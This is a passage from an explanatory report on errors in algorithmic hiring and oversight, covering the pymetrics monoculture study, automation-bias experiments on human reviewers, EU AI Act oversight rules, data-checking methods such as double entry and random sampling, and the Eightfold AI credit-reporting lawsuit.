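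Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has also chosen automated recruitment decisions for its joint enforcement work in 2027.

### Four million applications to one vendor

Researchers rarely get a vendor's records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is based on about 4.2 million applications obtained from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The applications came from about 3.4 million people, who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish current employees from other people who had played the games, and recommended applicants who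 scored above 0.5.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. Each of these positions had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a gap that chance alone was unlikely to produce.

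Pooling data from different jobs can hide such differences completely. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for a finance job, and the reverse for a warehouse job. Each job has a ratio of 0.67, but the combined ratio is 1. New York's rules let auditors pool data from different employers and jobs.

The positions with adverse impact received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes this figure as a share of applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position.

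An earlier study that pymetrics paid for was more reassuring. Outside researchers examined seven of the company's models and confirmed that it constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Both findings can be true, because a constraint that works on training data may not hold for a different mix of applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them. If rejections were independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, that share would be only about 3% (0.418⁴). The observed figures also exceeded the researchers' own baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate.

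This pattern doesn't show that the models were wrong, because many accurate models should reject someone who would do badly in many jobs. The researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 invented applications went to 108 large companies and rejections did look independent. But its designers had tried to make the CVs equally appealing, which would have removed most of the differences in quality that might lead employers to reject the same applicants.

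### How one vendor could repeat one error

The study didn't test whether the games recorded people's play correctly. It does describe how Pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. If a slow connection had made someone's reactions look late, the same wrong figures could have counted against them at every client they applied to in that time.

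The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, but few people applied to two employers that used the same model. In this dataset, an input error would probably have spread more widely through reused game results than through reused models.

CV parsers could cause the same problem. Suppose Ruiz applies to five employers, and any parser has a 10% chance of losing her dates. If all five use the same parser, there is a 10% chance that they all receive the wrong data. If they use five parsers that fail independently, the chance is one in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Different parsers probably fail on the same awkward layouts, so the real chance would lie between these figures. If one mistake by a shared parser led to all five rejections, Ruiz might reasonably read them as five separate judgments of her ability.

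An advantage of a shared vendor is that a single repair fixes the problem for every client. But somebody has to find the fault first, and outcome data may not reveal it. While preparing their data, Bommasani and colleagues found and corrected cases in which several employers had the same identification number. They also removed applications that had no score. Their analysis would therefore have missed any fault that stopped the software from producing a score, and wrong but plausible scores would have stayed in the data and looked normal.

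### What it would take to catch an input error

None of the audits in the table had all the information needed to trace an error like Ruiz's from the original document to the final decision.

| Audit | Original document | Data the software stored | Score or result | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audits | Not required | Not required | Yes | Not required |
| Privacy International | Yes, its own CVs | Only AI summaries | Yes | No reviewer |
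| Rhea and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No reviewer |
| Bommasani and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |

To find input errors, an auditor would start with real applications, chosen at random from everyone who applied, including people who fell below the cut-off or were filtered out by an opening question. For each application, the auditor would compare the CV with the extracted text, the stored fields, the points and the rank. In Ruiz's case, this would show the step at which eight years became zero. The rarer the errors are, the more applications the auditor would need to trace.

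The employer would have to keep the original file, the data as they stood on the day of the decision, and the version of the software. Otherwise, an auditor who ran the CV through a newer parser might get the right dates and conclude that nothing had gone wrong. If a language model had read the CV directly, the employer would need to keep the exact text the model received. The auditor could then correct the error and score the application again, several times if the scores varied between runs, to see whether the error had made a difference.

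In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith (2026) interviewed the researchers behind the pymetrics study, and Bana advised employers to let a random subset of applicants past screening and see how they fare. This would reveal good applicants the software had wrongly rejected, whatever the reason. But it would take longer than tracing records and wouldn't show whether the cause was a bad model or a lost date.

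The auditor would also need to know what the recruiter opened, decided and corrected. Suppose the auditor traces 200 applications and finds ten with wrong data that pushed a good applicant below the cut-off. The recruiter never opened seven of them. Of the other three, the recruiter rejected one with the CV open, interviewed another without noticing the error, and corrected the data for the third. The recruiter made good decisions on two of the three opened applications but detected the error in only one, so counting good decisions would overstate the detection rate.

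## Trials of changes to how people review scores

### What European law expects of reviewers

Few organisations trace records from the original document to the decision, so the main safeguard against a bad score is usually the person who reviews it. European law relies heavily on that person. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the EU law of that name, lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring as high-risk uses. Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses.

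These rules don't yet apply to hiring tools. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 set the start date at 2 December 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. A tool already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Ruiz's employer could therefore keep its current software for years without having to meet Article 14.

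It is also unclear what would count as compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has clearly defined "effective" oversight or how aware of automation bias a reviewer must be. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many applications a recruiter must review in an hour.

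Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. Exceptions cover consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders draw "strongly" on it, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). A score that keeps a recruiter from opening a CV would presumably count too.

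The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22. An early draft from the Council, which represents EU governments, appeared to drop these changes, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament had not begun, so the existing wording still applies.

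Green objects that such rules assume abilities people often lack. The policies in Green's survey rarely cite evidence that oversight protects anyone, and those that cite research on how people use algorithms usually express doubts about oversight. Green proposes that government agencies be required to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before using it.

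The best reply is that how well people oversee an algorithm depends on the task and the conditions. In Green's own experiments with Chen, people made forecasts that they could not check, but a reviewer can compare Ruiz's CV with a stored zero without forecasting anything. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can easily fail, and they describe what it needs to work, including training, enough time, the power to intervene, and errors that people can detect. They would also have developers and compliance officers share the job with the reviewer.

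This is a good reason to keep using reviewers, but it doesn't support a rule that only requires a person to see the score. Finding out whether a particular practice helps requires trials.

### Warnings, responsibility and less aggregated data

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, in *Check the box!* (2023), ran the trial closest to Ruiz's case. They asked 93 people, 90% of them full-time students, to act as recruiters for two jobs. For each job, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose five. The researchers planted three errors in each set. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister", an input error much like Ruiz's. Participants could discover the errors only by opening the applicants' pages.

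The trial combined three sets of instructions with two displays (a 3 × 2 design). A control group read only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read how the software extracted its data, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all the relevant information. A third group read that the GDPR obliged them to verify the assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Some participants in each group saw a single percentage for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

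The table shows the average results for the three sets of instructions.

| Measure | Control | Warned about errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

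For the first job, the warning nearly doubled the number of detail pages people opened, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. But the warned group was significantly ahead of the control group on only four of the paper's 18 measures of checking. Three of those four concerned transcripts of chatbot personality interviews, where nobody could have found the planted errors. In the published averages for the first job, warned participants spent about half as long as the control group on the applicants' main pages (121 seconds against 234). This may be a misprint, because the paper reports that all the measures tended to rise.

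The extra checking did not lead to significantly better choices. Picking at random would give 2.5 correct choices on average, and every group scored above four, so there was little room for improvement. Across all participants, those who opened more detail pages chose better applicants (correlations of 0.49 and 0.34 for the two jobs), but this may be because careful people do both. The warned participants nevertheless rated their decisions as better, but two of the four questions behind that rating were about whether they had considered all the information and checked the dashboard, so it partly measures effort.

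Participants didn't have to say what was wrong with an assessment, and the paper reports no separate result for the "Magister" error. Someone who chose that applicant might have noticed the missing title or might just have liked the rest of the application. The trial therefore measured whether participants checked and chose well, but not how often they detected errors.

Participants who read about their responsibility said they felt more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better. This is weak evidence that responsibility has no effect. With about 31 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference was at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

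The display made little difference either. People who saw a single percentage spent less time on the opening screen (106 seconds against 181 for the first job), but they checked about as much elsewhere and chose equally well. Kupfer and colleagues advise against highly aggregated scores, though they found no harm from them. Seeing three ratings instead of one would probably not have helped Ruiz, because all three would have come from the parser's data.

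In an older flight-simulator experiment, reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias. Those participants followed fewer wrong instructions from the computer aid, but they were just as likely as the others to miss events the aid failed to announce. Similar training might make a recruiter more willing to trust Ruiz's CV over her score once the two are side by side, but it probably wouldn't make the recruiter open a CV that nothing had flagged.

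### Letting people see the software fail

Training can show people the software making a mistake, as well as warn them that it might. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, with 24 people and a simulated control task like the one in the space capsule experiments. All of them knew the aid could fail, but only one group saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis.

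Five of the 24 participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, and they had generally checked less than the others. Five cases are too few to tell whether the training prevented such mistakes. The later capsule experiment on early failures was also inconclusive.

The content of the training probably matters too. A recruiter who sees the software overrate a weak applicant may learn to doubt its ratings, which helps against model errors. But the recruiter would learn to suspect the parser only by opening the CV behind an ordinary-looking score and finding that the software had lost some dates. This requires a training session with prepared examples, which is little work if the recruiter then reviews thousands of files. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest planting errors in live work.

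### Holding reviewers accountable

The weak result for responsibility seems to conflict with *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). In that flight simulator study, students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not held accountable.

Both results could be right. The dashboard trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and its control group may also have felt responsible already, because people in experiments expect the researchers to evaluate them. Checking was also easier in the simulator, where it took only a glance at the gauges, than in the dashboard, where it took several clicks for each applicant. A stronger motive may lead people to check when checking is that easy but not when it is tedious.

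Kupfer and colleagues offer another explanation, that accountability improves decisions when people have to justify how they decided, but not when they have to answer for the result. This fits their own trial poorly, because they told participants to expect questions about their reasoning.

Results from professionals are less encouraging. In a 1998 experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no difference. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Accountability may work only if people feel it, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

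An employer also has to choose what to hold recruiters accountable for. If managers ask only how quickly recruiters filled a vacancy and how the new employee is doing, recruiters have no reason to worry about Ruiz and may check even less. Asking them to explain a random sample of rejections, with the CVs open, would give them a reason. None of these trials tested that. Explaining 20 rejections at five minutes each would take 100 minutes.

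### Judging before seeing the score

In the apartment-price experiments, making their own estimate before seeing the advice seemed to protect people. Researchers have since tried this approach in other tasks, along with two milder versions that delay the advice or show it only on request.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested answers. Some people saw its suggestion only after giving their own answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Taken together, these groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People gave the worst ratings to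 the designs that reduced overreliance most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), a similar study of professionals, found a drawback. It gave 19 veterinary radiologists an AI tool for reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They may have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's. Recording a provisional diagnosis did not make the task take longer.

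In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in simulated cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgment.

In hiring, changes to how people review scores have so far mainly improved recruiters' morale. In *Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2021), 122 people completed five rounds of a selection task. Those who received an automated ranking after reading about the applicants were more satisfied with their decisions than those who received it first, and they gained confidence faster. The study found no clear improvement in the decisions.

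The drawback in the X-ray study matters most when errors are rare. Suppose a share q of scores is wrong. If judging first makes recruiters follow wrong scores less often by g and correct scores less often by h, it increases the number of good decisions only when

q × g > (1 − q) × h

If 2% of scores are wrong and g is 15 percentage points, judging first does more good than harm only if h is below about 0.3 points. If h were two points, more than about 12% of scores would have to be wrong. This assumes that every departure from a correct score is a mistake, which is too strict for a hiring decision but roughly right for a diagnosis.

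Recruiters could largely avoid this trade-off by entering only facts from the CV, for software to check, before they see the score. That would give them no new reason to overrule a score whose inputs are correct.

Changing when reviewers see scores cannot help if they never open the applicant's file. Reading all 200 applications before seeing any scores would take nearly 17 hours at five minutes each, using up most of the time the ranking was meant to save. Even a 30-second delay for each applicant would add 100 minutes.

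### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers seem much safer than one. If each misses 40% of wrong inputs, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 16% (0.4²). But two people who see the same score on the same screen are unlikely to be independent. In general,

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. If m is 0.4 and r is 0.5, both reviewers miss 28% of the errors. If r is 1, they always miss the same ones, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

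In the flight simulator study that included the course on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also found that two-person crews missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone.

One possible reason is that people make less effort when they think someone else is checking too. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) found signs of this in *Lean back or lean in?*, in which 42 people looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half believed a robot had inspected the boards before them. Late in the task, those working alone found an average of 4.2 defects and those working after the robot found 3.3, although both groups searched about equally thoroughly. The second group seems to have looked without taking in what they saw, as some students in the capsule experiments did.

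The AI Act requires a second reviewer for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which includes systems that pick out faces in a crowd. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate checks prevent one reviewer from copying the other's answer. But both would be looking at the same photographs, and if one reviewer mistakes two similar faces for the same person, the other often will too.

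A second recruiter who saw only Ruiz's score of 47 would miss the error. There would be a good chance of exposing it if the second recruiter received her CV without the score or the first recruiter's verdict, and had to write down her years of experience. Someone would have to read every file checked this way a second time, so an employer would probably do it only for a sample.

### Whether the effects last

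Most of these experiments were short, while a recruiter may use the same software for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. They divide the effect of such advice into two parts:

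total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is what happens when someone first receives the advice, and the habituation effect is the further change from receiving it repeatedly.

A warning's effect can also be divided into a part that lasts and a part that fades. If a new warning raised the share of CVs that recruiters opened by 12 percentage points, but 10 of those points disappeared as recruiters got used to it, the lasting gain would be 2 points. A one-session trial would measure the full 12. Kupfer and colleagues sensibly recommend repeating warnings at intervals, but they gave theirs only once.

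Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. An employer could test a warning similarly by introducing it to different recruiters in different months and comparing how many CVs they open. To measure error detection, the employer would also have to record which wrong inputs the recruiters found.

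### The evidence for each practice

Only the dashboard trial included a wrong input, and its results do not include how many people found the error. The figures for added time in hiring are rough estimates where the trials did not measure it.

| Practice | Evidence | Were wrong inputs tested? | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about errors | Kupfer and colleagues: more checking on some measures, no better choices. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues: fewer wrong instructions followed, as many events missed | Partly, with one misread title for each job | A paragraph to read, or a short course |
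| Stressing responsibility | Kupfer and colleagues: no significant effect, in a small trial | Partly, as above | Almost none |
| Less aggregated data | Kupfer and colleagues: no difference in choices | Partly, as above | 43 to 75 more seconds on the opening screen for ten applicants |
| Failures in training | Bahner and colleagues: more checking, too few mistakes to show a benefit | No | One training session |
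| Accountability | Skitka, Mosier and Burdick: less automation bias among students. Mosier and colleagues: no effect when imposed on pilots | No | Perhaps five minutes for each decision explained |
| Judging first | Agudo and colleagues: less harm from wrong advice. Fogliato and colleagues: less agreement with right and wrong advice | No | None in the X-ray study, but nearly 17 hours to read 200 applications |
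| Delaying the score or showing it on request | Buçinca and colleagues: less reliance on wrong advice, in results pooled with judging first | No | 30 seconds a case for the delay, or one click |
| Second reviewer | Skitka, Mosier and colleagues: crews did no better than individuals | No | Up to double the review time |

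## Checks on the data that do not depend on an alert reviewer

Warnings, training and second reviewers are meant to make people more careful, but they do not help an applicant whose file nobody opens. An employer can also check the data directly. Software can test every record before computing a score, and staff can trace records back to the CVs regardless of the applicant's rank.

### Rules that run before scoring

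The simplest rules test whether a value is possible. WJEC's *How input data is checked for errors*, a guide for computing students, describes presence checks, which make sure a required field contains something, and lookup checks, which accept only items from a fixed list. A range check would reject an entry of 190 years for an applicant's experience. But a value can pass such rules and still be wrong, as in WJEC's example of a correctly formatted postcode that belongs to a different address.

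Ruiz's false zero would pass both a presence check and a range check. If the software had marked the total as missing, a presence check could have stopped the record and sent it to a person.

A consistency rule compares fields with each other. For example, it might flag any record that lists an employer but zero years of experience. The table shows how three rules would handle four possible errors in Ruiz's record.

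| Stored record | Experience must be 0 to 50 years | Every job must have dates | An employer must mean some experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both jobs, no dates, zero years | Passes | Flagged | Flagged |
| Both jobs, dates for the hospital only, three years | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
| Hospital job only, three years | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Another applicant's full work history | Passes | Passes | Passes |

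The last two records are complete and consistent, so these rules can't find the error. That takes a second reading of the CV.

### Typing the data twice

Researchers who type up paper questionnaires often enter everything twice and let software highlight the differences. This is called double entry, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *Paper Survey Data Entry* requires it for all paper surveys. The alternative is visual checking, in which someone compares the screen with the paper.

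In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) compared single entry, checking by eye and double entry with 195 students, who each entered 30 data sheets. Students who checked by eye made about 31 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who only typed the data once. When Barchard and Pace calculated a common measure of a questionnaire's reliability, the data from 66% of the students who had checked by eye gave a wrong value.

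*Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) reports a smaller experiment in which 38 students tried to correct errors planted in a spreadsheet of 680 values. An average of 12.4 errors remained after visual checking and 0.5 after double entry. When someone read the paper copy aloud to a student watching the screen, 1.1 remained, but only seven students used that method.

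A recruiter who compares Ruiz's CV with her stored data is checking by eye, so these results support the earlier suggestion that recruiters type in the years shown on the CV and let software make the comparison.

The benefit seems smaller in professional work. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled error rates from medical studies published between 1978 and 2008.

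| Method | Share of values that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Picking facts out of medical records | 6.57% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% |
| Typing once | 0.29% |
| Typing twice | 0.14% |

Here double entry only halved the error rate, perhaps because trained staff make few typing errors. The rates also come from different studies, so the comparison is rough. Picking facts out of medical records, which is much like a CV parser's job, had by far the highest error rate. If the parser misses Ruiz's years at the bus company, two typists who copy its output will agree on an incomplete record, so the second reading has to start from the CV.

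### When two extractors share a weakness

An employer could automate the second reading by running two parsers and sending every disagreement to a person. This works well for random errors, but it fails when both parsers make the same mistake, for instance because both read two-column pages one column at a time.

Suppose each parser gets the experience wrong on 50 of 1,000 CVs. On 30 of these, a two-column layout makes both parsers store the same wrong value. The other 20 errors fall on different CVs for each parser. The parsers then disagree on 40 CVs, and checking those would correct 20 of the first parser's 50 errors. They agree on the other 960, including the 30 that both got wrong. The 96% agreement rate would look reassuring, and nobody would check Ruiz's record because the parsers agree on it.

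Running an AI check several times can catch errors that a single run misses. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had one language model check another's medical answers against official guidelines. A single run found 36% to 41% of the genuine errors, and three runs together found 71% to 80%, about what one would expect if each run missed errors independently. But the main audit covered only statements that the checker had flagged, so errors that every run missed probably weren't counted.

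The checker also raised many false alarms, since only about half of the statements it flagged were wrong. When the system rewrote flagged statements, its corrections introduced 35% of the genuine errors that remained in the final answers. This is a good reason to have a person, rather than software, settle disagreements.

Two readings are more useful if they are likely to fail in different ways. One parser could read the text in the PDF and the other an image of the page, although both would miss a page lost in the upload. A form that asked Ruiz for her years of experience would be more independent, because the layout of her CV couldn't affect her answer. She might exaggerate or mistype, but a mismatch between eight and zero would prompt somebody to check the CV.

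### Tracing a random sample to the CVs

Some errors will pass all these checks and affect scores. The employer can look for them by checking a random sample of all applications against the CVs, as in the audit outlined earlier, rather than checking only the high-ranked files that recruiters open.

The chance that the sample reveals at least one error is

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

where p is the share of records with an error, d is the chance that a checker notices an error in a record, and n is the number of records in the sample. The table assumes that 2% of records contain an error.

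| Records checked | Perfect checkers (d = 1) | Checkers who find 60% of errors (d = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 45% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% |
| 200 | 98% | 91% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 97% |

Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16% to 30% for human inspection in other fields, so 60% may be a little pessimistic. The formula also assumes far more applications than checks. If four of Ruiz's 200 fellow applicants had wrong data, a perfect check of 100 applications would find at least one of the four 94% of the time.

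If checkers find no errors in a sample of n records, the upper limit on the error rate p, at 95% confidence, is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If perfect checkers find no errors in 300 records, the employer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the checkers typically catch only 60% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

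The US food-benefit programme SNAP uses this kind of sampling. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits, and auditors re-examine their files and interview them again (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). This is more thorough than tracing a CV, because an interview can reveal income that appears in no document.

Checking a random sample of records is a better way to find faults than to find the people they harmed. In the earlier example of ten vacancies and 2,000 applicants, 40 applicants had wrong data and four of them lost a place in the top 20. Checking a random sample of 300 applicants would cost £900, at £3 a check. The sample would include six of the 40 on average, but there would be a 52% chance that it included none of the four. To find those four, the employer would have to trace each error it found to its cause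 and search all 2,000 records for the same fault.

### Planting known errors

An employer can estimate d, the detection rate used in all these calculations, by planting errors. Suppose reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 40%, and also find 12 real errors in the same batch of files. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the batch contained about 30 real errors (12 / 0.4), and about 18 remain.

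This estimate is rough because only 50 errors were seeded. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%, which would put the number of real errors between about 22 and 45. A bigger problem is the assumption that seeded and real errors are equally hard to spot. If the seeded errors were unusually obvious and reviewers caught only 20% of the real ones, there would be 60 real errors and 48 would remain. Modelling the seeded errors on mistakes the parser has actually made, such as lost dates in two-column CVs, would make the test fairer.

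Airport security has long used a similar method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the officer afterwards that it was a test. Laboratory research gives some reason to expect this to help. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who ran the visual search experiment described earlier, reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007) that several attempts to make people better at finding rare targets failed, but brief retraining sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped during later periods when targets were rare. In a 2013 study, the team found that newly trained airport officers also missed more weapons when few bags contained one.

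Seeding files with known errors can change the detection rate it is meant to measure. Adding 50 errors to 1,000 files that already contain 30 makes errors much more common, and reviewers may find a smaller share of them once the seeding stops.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI's scores and reasons. To plant errors, the researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors.

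Raters disagreed with the wrong score 44% of the time on the 26 planted errors that the researchers judged valid. The rate was 29% for two-point errors and 55% for four-point errors. Raters also disagreed with 10% of the scores that were roughly right. At those rates, if 2% of 1,000 scores were wrong, raters would disagree with about nine of the 20 wrong scores and 98 of the others.

The raters seldom changed their own ratings, whether the AI's score was right or wrong. That is less worrying than it sounds, because they had already rated each video without the AI and could reject a wrong score by leaving their rating alone. The 44% figure may be too high for ordinary work, since Dong and colleagues kept only errors that raters could verify from the video. The figure also measures disagreement with a score, so testing whether recruiters can find Ruiz's zero would require planting errors in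 the inputs instead.

Seeded cases must not affect real applicants. A real person whose record was altered could lose a job if nobody restored it, and even an invented applicant could take 20th place from a real one. It is safest to use invented applicants in a copy of the system or in a vacancy that doesn't exist. If the employer wants to test recruiters during live work, the software should rank the real applicants first and then add the invented ones as extra files. Someone who doesn't review applications should keep the list of seeded cases and confirm that the software has removed them before anyone sends invitations, calculates selection rates or trains a model on the results.

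### Choosing which records to check

Random samples measure the error rate, but most of the records in them are correct. An employer with limited staff can correct more errors by checking the records most likely to be wrong. Chohlas-Wood's study of SNAP, published in November 2026, compares two ways of choosing those records. From October 2027, states must cover part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of benefit spending.

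In the first method, a statistical model predicts which cases contain an error, and reviewers search those with the highest predicted risk. In the second, an AI compares the documents with the data staff entered and flags specific discrepancies. The study also combined the two by having reviewers check flagged cases first, in order of risk, and then search the rest.

This was a simulation that used errors from real government audits. No AI read any case files, and no reviewers checked any flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right. Checking a flag would take five minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time. Searching one part of a case, such as earned income, would take ten minutes and succeed 50% of the time.

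Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above the 6% threshold. On those assumptions, the combined method brought 26 of them below it, risk scores alone brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where risk scores alone and the combined method both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time. This comparison leaves out the work of building the AI system and connecting it to the states' software.

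Much of the sevenfold difference comes from the assumptions. A reviewer checking flags would correct an error every 7.8 minutes on average (5 / (0.8 × 0.8)). A reviewer searching part of a case would need 20 minutes per corrected error, even if every search covered a real error. If only half of the flags were right, as in the medical study by Masimov and colleagues, each correction would take 12.5 minutes, so checking flags would still be faster. The combined method also stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time. But these variations don't measure how well an AI would read actual case files.

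The simulated AI could detect a wage that staff had copied wrongly from a payslip, but not a job the household had never mentioned. The error in Ruiz's record is like the wrong wage, because her CV contradicts the stored data. If a flag read "CV lists eight years, record shows zero", the recruiter would know exactly what to compare. The AI would need to read the original CV, though, because the dates might already be missing from the parser's output. The employer would still need to check a random sample to find errors the flags missed.

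### Letting people correct their own records

Ruiz knows where she worked and has the most to lose from an error, so she would be an excellent checker if she could see her data. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 gives people access to reports that credit bureaus and background check companies compile about them. An employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it plans to get such a report, and must have their written permission. If it intends to reject someone because of the report, it must first notify them and give them a copy (New England Biz Law Update, 2026).

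The company that compiled the report must also follow reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible, show people their information and its sources on request, and investigate anything they dispute. These rights would have helped Ruiz only if the report included her work history, since she could not have found the error from a score of 47 alone. They also don't catch every fault, as in the Equifax case, where the scores were wrong even though the credit reports were right.

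In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers, arguing that the FCRA covers its scores. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed by Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, says the software gives each candidate a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and that employers often discard low-ranked applications unread. It alleges that Eightfold adds data from sources such as LinkedIn and gives applicants no chance to see or correct the result. Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. The complaint's account of her applications doesn't identify an error in her data, which is unsurprising if she never saw the data.

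Eightfold disputes the allegations. According to Jacobs, in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, a spokesperson said the company uses only information from candidates and its employer customers and does not "scrape social media". In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, the kind of company the Act regulates. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the motion.

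The central question is whether Eightfold assembles and evaluates information about applicants for others, or only supplies a tool that employers use to do this themselves. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, an opinion article, supports the company. It compares Eightfold to a seller of database software, which does not become a reporting agency when customers store personal data in its product. The comparison is weaker if, as the complaint alleges, Eightfold also uses outside sources and data from other employers. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that a company using such data to produce hiring scores could fall under the Act, but it later withdrew that guidance.

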